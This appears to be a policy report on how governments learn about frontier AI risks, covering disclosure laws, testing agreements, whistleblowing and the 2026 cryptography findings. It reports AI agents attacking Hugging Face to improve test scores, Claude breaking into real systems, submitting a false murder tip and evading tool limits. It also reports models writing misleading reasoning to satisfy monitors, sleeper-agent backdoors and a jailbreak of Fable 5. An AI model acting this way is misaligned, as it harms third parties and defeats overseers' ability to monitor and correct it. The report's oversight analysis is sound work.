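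Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, was the victim in the case that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe. It announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated the attack to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. For several days, an official relying on public information would have known that an AI had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose AI it was.

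In another case, the government learned of the behaviour without waiting for the developer, because its own testing body was running the model. In a hacking exercise, the UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was their practice then, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October.

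Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, and withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. At least part of the US government therefore has details that the public record lacks, but a legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill might not have them.

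### Warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. The New York Times saw the messages and published the story on 29 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of it.

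*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesperson said that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted at once on weaknesses that researchers reported. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. The Times had seen the emails, so the exchange is better documented than most claims anonymous employees make about their bosses. There is only the employees' word against the company's general assurance on whether anything changed afterwards.

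The emails are a clear example of information that matters to a government's decisions. The two employees knew that OpenAI was monitoring the tests too loosely to be sure of catching an attack by the models, though they did not know that one would happen. A government that had read the emails could have asked the company to improve its monitoring before the tests went ahead, but the warning went no further than a few executives. It may not have spread far even within the company, since employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president and its security chief made most of the day-to-day security decisions, with little involvement from Altman. Knowledge is spread among different people in a company, as it is in a government, and some of what a company could tell officials has never reached the people who would tell them.

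Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people who said that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. They argued that controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about the technology. If they were right, rival governments may have been able to learn some facts that the US government did not have.

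In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this kind of silence in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their models' abilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the risks of different kinds of harm, but had only weak obligations to share it with governments. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risk. The letter included no specific secrets, so a sceptic could dismiss it as a grievance more easily than the emails the Times obtained two years later.

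### The developers' own estimates of danger

Some developers publish their risk estimates. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not cover cases in which people set out to do harm. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, so officials can read how it reasons about the danger.

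An estimate of this kind is limited evidence because it comes from the company that wants to sell the model. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". An argument about one summer's models is also weak evidence about much stronger models a year later. Disclosure has been uneven too. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, in 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had found dangerous abilities or had looked for them.

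### How firms manage what they know about risk

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four practices that can keep outsiders from understanding a risk. Firms can influence what research anyone does and how, control who sees the results inside and outside the company, shape how far people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging the risk.

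Cases from those industries illustrate each practice. In 1954 American cigarette companies set up a research committee and steered its money away from the question of whether smoking causes cancer, which affected what evidence was produced. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline ran several trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents but had published only one when New York's attorney general sued in 2004. The chemical company DuPont learned in 1981 that a compound used to make Teflon could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later accused it of withholding this information for two decades. The examples for trust and acknowledgement also come from the tobacco industry. A 1969 company memo described doubt as the industry's "product", and in 1994 seven chief executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

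The comparison with AI holds better for some practices than for others. The leading developers clearly acknowledge the general risk, whereas no tobacco company of the 1960s would have warned investors that its product might end humanity. The control of visibility is a closer match, although Anthropic had a good reason for withholding the names of hacked organisations and did inform the government. OpenAI's reported answer to its two employees concerns the production of evidence. Executives who decline to monitor a test more closely ensure that there is less to know, and so less to conceal. A duty to disclose would not have helped much there, because it only obliges a company to share what it has found.

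### What governments know and companies do not

Intelligence agencies, for their part, know things about hostile states that no AI company could find out by itself, such as which foreign groups are trying to steal models and how. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that no private company could match the government's expertise in defending against other states. It cited an Energy Department programme that already shared intelligence about threats with the operators of vital infrastructure, and proposed similar help for AI companies.

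A tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one, and most of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, to assess its models. In 2025 the two announced a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. Neither could have done this alone, because Anthropic lacked the classified knowledge and the agency had not built the model.

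Public evidence is not enough to judge how much the agencies know about frontier AI in general. Officials may understand the dangers of theft, espionage and some weapons better than developers do. But to learn what an unreleased model can do, they depend on the company for access, even when they do the testing themselves.

### Hidden facts and shared ignorance

In a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and performed them. On a Philadelphia police website, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

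Failing to detect an incident is different from failing to report it. For 72 days, Anthropic had a record of what its model had done but had not read it properly, so it did not know there was anything to report. For the next nine days, Anthropic knew and the police did not. Only those nine days were an information asymmetry in the ordinary sense. The police had the false tip all along but had not read it properly either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) explains that they found it in the website's records once Anthropic told them to look, and that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

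A much more serious incident went unnoticed for longer. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The search missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in, dating from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this turned up nothing else as serious. For about seven months Anthropic could not have told any government about the January break-in,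 because it did not know about it. Its finding that there was nothing else as serious also rests partly on Claude's own judgement, because staff could not read 9.2 million transcripts themselves.

Even developers do not know everything about their own models. Tests show what a model did under certain conditions, and it may have abilities that the testers never thought to look for. In 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer studied the multiple-choice tests that OpenAI had used to measure the biological risk of an earlier model, o1-preview. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

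A model may also behave differently when there are signs that someone is testing it. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed every safety test but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. The experiment proved that such tests can fail, but the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so it did not show that any commercial model works this way. Developers have also long relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 2026 Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes omitted their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version that satisfied the monitors. If that is right, the engineers who know these models best are losing one of their main ways of finding out what the models would do.

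The landlord's remedy depends on which of these gaps she faces. If the tenant has noticed the leaking valve, he can tell her. If he has a gauge that he never reads, one of them can read it. But if nobody knows whether the cylinders would survive a fire, he can't tell her, however honest he is, and someone has to run a test. Ezell and Bucknall's proposals cover all three cases, since they would protect whistleblowers, limit commercial confidentiality, and require firms to carry out particular experiments.

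Whether a developer knew of a problem also affects what it can say in its own defence. A company that kept quiet about a failed safeguard cannot easily claim that the government accepted the risk of that failure. If nobody knew, the company has a better case, because the Bletchley signatories had stated in writing that they did not fully understand what these models could do. It is harder to decide whether a government can give informed permission for a danger no one can measure than whether anyone lied to it.

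## How does information reach governments, and where does it stop?

Governments can learn about frontier AI through inspections, laws that require companies to report problems, or warnings from company employees. These channels differ in how early they start, whether anyone checks what a company provides, and what the company risks by withholding information.

### Testing by agreement

In 2023 three leading AI companies pledged to give the British government early access to their models. That same week, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that access alone would not let officials anticipate developments. Officials who try out a finished model do so after training is over, learn little about the computing power used to train it, and may lack the skill to repeat the company's harder tests. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies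 to send reports before training, during it, and before and after release, ideally with a month's notice of both training and release. The reports would cover test results and computing power, including the type of chip and the location of the data centre.

Britain still relies mainly on companies giving the UK AISI access to their models, usually before release. The institute's staff run their own tests, discuss the results with the company and publish some of their findings. This access can include models without their usual safeguards, as with Claude Mythos 5. But the institute is not a regulator and cannot demand access or forbid a release, so a company can legally decline to share a model.

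The American arrangement is similar. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI can now evaluate the five companies' models before and after public release and carry out related research. A department spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic deals as memoranda of understanding, which are not normally legally binding.

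Testing lets officials see for themselves what a model does, which is a great advantage over any written report. But both arrangements are timed around release, so they can miss months of internal deployment. And now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, even a thorough test might inform only a few people in the executive branch.

### European duties

The European Union can compel companies to provide information. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission can receive this notice during training. It then knows that a powerful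 model is coming, but very little about what the model will be able to do.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the models against theft, and to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies the details. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the European market, a report on its risks. They have two days to first report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although it must still comply with the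 Act in some other way.

The Commission can check what a company tells it by demanding documents or evaluating a model, either itself or through experts. It can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market. It gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. A company that breaks the rules, or answers a request for information with false or incomplete material, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials have to protect trade secrets, so the public may never see most of what the AI Office receives.

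EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, an opinion piece from October, points out that Europe is enforcing binding rules although it produces almost none of the world's frontier models. By early December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations before the end of the month. Hugging Face had announced the attack in July, so the Commission was using its powers to find out more about an event that was already public.

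The Act's main gap concerns models that never go on sale, because its duties apply largely to models that a company places on the EU market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage, excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided that they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research in San Francisco could therefore argue that it did not have to send EU regulators a risk report on it.

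### California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. California may therefore have information about unreleased models that the EU's AI Office does not.

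A government that receives only a summary of an assessment may not know very much, because the summary can leave out most of the assessment. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not give the office power to inspect a model and check whether a statement is true.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone tampering with or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially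 higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face, the most severe case of its kind so far, injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it to California unless its models had also deceived the company in this way. The same is probably true of most of the tens of thousands of incidents that companies were investigating in September.

The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, and federal and other state agencies. From 2027, it must also publish an annual summary that does not name any company. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum European fine for a company with $10 billion in annual sales would be $300 million.

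Officials have not yet received any information under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline will help only once a company has noticed the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, so a 72-hour limit would have started only then.

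### Employees and subpoenas

An employee can report a problem at any stage, including before training begins. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously within the company and must send them monthly updates on its response.

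SB 53 does not protect many of the people who might notice a problem. An engineer who sees a model misbehave while working on an unrelated product may not qualify. The law also does not protect leaks to journalists, which is how the public learned of the two OpenAI employees who had warned about weak monitoring. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous tips, but these measures matter less than they might because most of the people who train frontier models work in California.

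A subpoena lets the government decide what information to demand. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

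The FTC can therefore obtain internal emails like those the OpenAI employees sent, which no safety test would uncover. But it has to know roughly what to ask for, and its inquiry began after some of the incidents had happened. It is legally concerned with whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and a company could be entirely honest with its customers while training something dangerous.

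Congress has the same power but needs a majority willing to use it. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology inquiries that lawmakers have promised, with AI companies among the categories. Legislators who voted on AI in 2026 did so without any information these inquiries may produce.

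Companies can also warn an intelligence agency directly, as several did in 2026 when their models found weaknesses in encryption.

| Route | Who tells whom, and when | Does anyone check? | Who may see it | If the company withholds it | Earliest stage it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI testing | Company lends a model to the institute, usually before release | Yes, the institute runs its own tests | Institute and company; the public sees selected results | No legal penalty | Near release |
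| CAISI testing | Five companies give the centre access before and after release | Yes, the centre runs its own tests | Officials in the executive branch | No statutory penalty | Near release |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, reports risks by market launch, and reports incidents within 2 to 15 days | The Commission can demand documents and test models | AI Office, under confidentiality rules | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Bare notice during training; most of the detail near release |
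| California's SB 53 | Large developer sends summaries on internal use, normally every three months; any frontier developer reports critical incidents within 15 days | No routine check | Emergency office, which may share with other officials | Up to $1 million per violation | Internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer reports incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Not yet in operation | New office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Internal use, if a reportable incident happens |
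| Whistleblowing | Employee tells a manager or public authority at any time | Only if the recipient investigates | Whoever receives the report | Silence carries no penalty; retaliation may | Training |
| FTC subpoena | Company hands over documents and testimony on demand | Investigators can compare the two | FTC, and Congress if it asks | Court order | Training and internal use, usually after the event |
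| Private warning to the NSA | Company tells the agency when it chooses | Yes, if the agency has the expertise | People the agency decides to brief | No known penalty | Internal testing |

None of these routes gives officials a regular, checked account of a model still in training. The 2023 American reporting rule would have come closer, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governments usually see more in other industries. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products to assess their effect on consumers.

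### What silence tells a regulator

Governments may not need to compel disclosure at all. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show that, under the right conditions, a sceptical buyer can get the truth out of a seller who has no duty to disclose it. The same reasoning applies to a regulator and an AI company.

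Suppose every model has a danger score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Each company knows its own model's score and can prove it at no cost. It can stay silent but cannot lie. The regulator imposes restrictions in proportion to the score, or to its best guess if the company stays silent.

At first the regulator might guess that silent companies have an average score of 50. Every company with a score below 50 then gains by proving it. Once they do, the remaining silent companies all score between 50 and 100, so the regulator raises its guess to 75. Now the companies between 50 and 75 gain by speaking, and the guess rises to 87.5. This continues until only a company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from speaking. The regulator can then infer that any silent company has the worst score, so it learns every company's score without forcing anyone to disclose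 it.

The argument depends on the regulator knowing that each company has a score to report. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) analyzes what happens when the regulator does not know this. Suppose that only half the companies have tested their models, and that an untested company cannot prove it has no results. An untested company is silent because it has nothing to report, and its expected score is 50. A company that has tested its model and found a very high score can then stay silent and be mistaken for an untested one.

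The regulator's guess settles at the point where a company with exactly that score doesn't care whether it speaks. If a fraction p of companies have results, this point is

100 × (1 − √(1 − p)) / p.

When p is one half, it comes to about 59. Out of 100 companies, 50 have no results and stay silent. Of the 50 with results, about 29 score below 59 and publish, while about 21 score above 59 and hide their results. The regulator sees 71 silent companies and treats each as if its model scored 59. This is too harsh on the typical untested company and far too lenient on a company that knows its model scores 95. Even when 99 percent of companies have results, those with scores above about 91 can still hide them.

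AI companies are often in this position. If Anthropic had known about Claude's January break-in and kept it secret, an official would have seen the same silence as when the company did not know. The result also weakens for two other reasons. Disclosure can give competitors a training method or show attackers how to break a safeguard, so a company may have an honest reason to keep quiet. And a regulator that relies on voluntary agreements cannot restrict a company merely for saying nothing.

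Requiring companies to hand over test results would stop them from hiding what they have found, but it could give them a reason not to test. Mulani and Whittlestone raised this problem with their own proposal and suggested assurances about how officials could use the information, perhaps including protection from legal liability. The EU instead requires developers of the most powerful models to test them. A company that says it has no results is then admitting to a breach, so the regulator can infer something even when a company hands over nothing. This works only for tests that the law or the code requires and for models that the law covers.

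### The cryptography findings of 2026

The encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough without the key. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer of 2026 that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics involved. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and the matter stayed secret for months.

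On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two newer cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers found that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agency did not name the companies or the algorithms, and it was unclear whether it meant Anthropic's paper or something else.

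On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrencies had plunged by then, and mixed messages had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was.

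This process succeeded in getting a dangerous fact to someone who could act on it. The companies reported findings from their laboratories months before the public heard, apparently without being legally required to. The NSA understood what the findings meant and published its warning sooner than the companies had expected. There was also good reason for secrecy, since describing the weakness would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit it.

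It is less clear that the government's request had much effect. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept testing after officials asked them to stop expanding their encryption research. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the weaknesses before or after the request.

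### Who was outside the circle

Britain has its own codebreakers and a respected AI testing institute, but it learned of the discovery from the United States. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred questions to the NSA about who had made it and why the details were secret.

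Some private companies were also told before most governments. Eight technology firms, including Amazon, Apple and Cloudflare, joined the American warning on 2 December after private briefings, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). "Yes, we were briefed on something," said Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic. These companies run the systems that need repair, so there was a practical case for telling them early.

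European officials had to reassure the public while lacking reliable information themselves. *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo's summary of a Politico report, describes governments sharing what they knew with one another while the European Commission held internal consultations. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, wondered whether Europeans would ever see the algorithms and expected the most important information to reach them late. The AI Act offered little obvious help because the companies had made the discoveries with models they had not put on the market.

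Europeans had made the same complaint in the spring, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at finding security flaws in software. Europe uses the affected programs as much as America does, but European officials had only partial information from the US to interpret, according to Zerkalo. By the summer, Britain's testers were running a Mythos model themselves. In July the Commission proposed a plan for AI and cybersecurity, which *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Euronews, 2026) discusses alongside the EU's dependence on American models. The EU has by far the strongest legal powers of any government in the table, including the right to impose fines. Britain has almost no such powers, yet it got better access through a company's goodwill and an old intelligence alliance.

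American legislators were probably not informed either, though the evidence for this is weaker. None of the published accounts mentions a briefing for Congress. The intelligence committees may have received one in secret, since federal law requires intelligence agencies to keep them informed of significant intelligence activities. Even then, the great majority of members would not have been briefed, nor would state governments.

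The finding mattered to decisions those officials were making. Matishak and Martin report that in June, around the time the private conversations were starting, President Trump signed an order giving federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the newer encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. A legislator deciding how much to spend on the federal move, and how soon, would have wanted to know that. Still, knowing about the finding might not have changed every decision. Britain's cybersecurity centre knew about it and kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030.

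### Understanding what arrives

Kolt and colleagues list four things a government body needs to make good use of what developers report: the security to keep it secret, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. Few bodies have all four. The UK AISI has the technical skill but no power to stop a release. The AI Office has that power, but in 2025 it had only about 125 staff for all its work. California's emergency office can receive reports but may have nobody qualified to question them. CAISI's independence is doubtful as long as its staff report informally to the White House.

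According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only US federal agency with both the skill and the people to test the top models by attacking them and to handle a sudden crisis in encryption. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Maryland. But its main business is intelligence, so the findings go to the part of government least likely to share them.

Official ambitions have grown since 2023, when Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a British pilot staffed by a policy manager and two experts. By 2025 the UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government supercomputers. Testers need computing power because they may have to run a model thousands of times to catch something it does only rarely. An agency without enough of its own has to use the company's machines or accept the company's figures.

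Encryption was also unusually easy for a government to check, because a mathematical weakness either exists or doesn't, and the NSA employs some of the world's best people at finding them. A report that a model sometimes evades its monitors is much harder to assess. Officials would need to know how often it happens, under what conditions, and whether the company has looked in the right places. Anthropic needed Claude's help to search its own transcripts for break-ins. A government that received those transcripts would also need an AI to read them, and the best AIs for the job would come from the companies it was trying to check.

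## Did the United States move in 2026 from leaving developers alone to approving their models?

When CAISI signed new testing agreements in May 2026, officials were still "not blocking releases", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Eight weeks later, the Commerce Secretary announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "approve" a model. In December, Axios reported that the administration had rejected several other models.

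If the landlord began checking each delivery of gas cylinders and sending some back, she would be permitting the ones she let in, not just tolerating them. The United States may have made a similar change with AI models in 2026, though officials did much of the checking in secret.

### From Mythos to the executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it alarmed an administration with little patience for AI safety. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, soon held two meetings about such models, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new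 AI models* (2026).

Officials knew by then that a private company had built a powerful hacking tool, but they had not settled who should examine the next one. The spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do it, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The legal site Lawfare could not identify any authority that would let the president force companies to submit to vetting, though it thought existing law allowed voluntary testing.

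President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works as follows:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
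3. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

The 30-day access period was a compromise. A draft that the administration rejected in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, not to the public as some news reports said, so officials may have a model for more than 30 days before the public gets it.

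Developers don't have to hand over a model, but they cannot refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, who runs the think tank Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA would apply it using a benchmark that companies could neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA may not even tell a developer the result.

The order contains no instructions for what to do if testers find something alarming. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, criticised this omission in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review".

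In Trump's executive order of 2 June, the government asked to look at frontier models but disclaimed any power under it to stop them. A clause says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Collin Hogue-Spears, a director at the software security company Black Duck, argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that Trump had no choice, because voluntary review was the most he could set up without Congress.

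### Ten days later

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter to the press, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

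Officials acted on a finding by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were right, the government had taken Fable 5 off the market for something that models still on sale could do.

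The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding questions more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders could not check this against CAISI's findings. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) had already raised reports that the centre was under orders to stop publishing its findings.

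The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked closely with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, told the news site CyberScoop that he welcomed the decision, but he warned against making policy case by case.

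*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order of 2 June. They did contradict it politically, but the two can coexist legally. Trump's clause limits only what that section of the order authorizes, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used.

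Export controls are an awkward way to regulate a model. They restrict who may have access to a technology, so a company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. The controls also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the two models in their work. But the Commerce Department did not forbid Anthropic to train a stronger model.

### GPT-5.6

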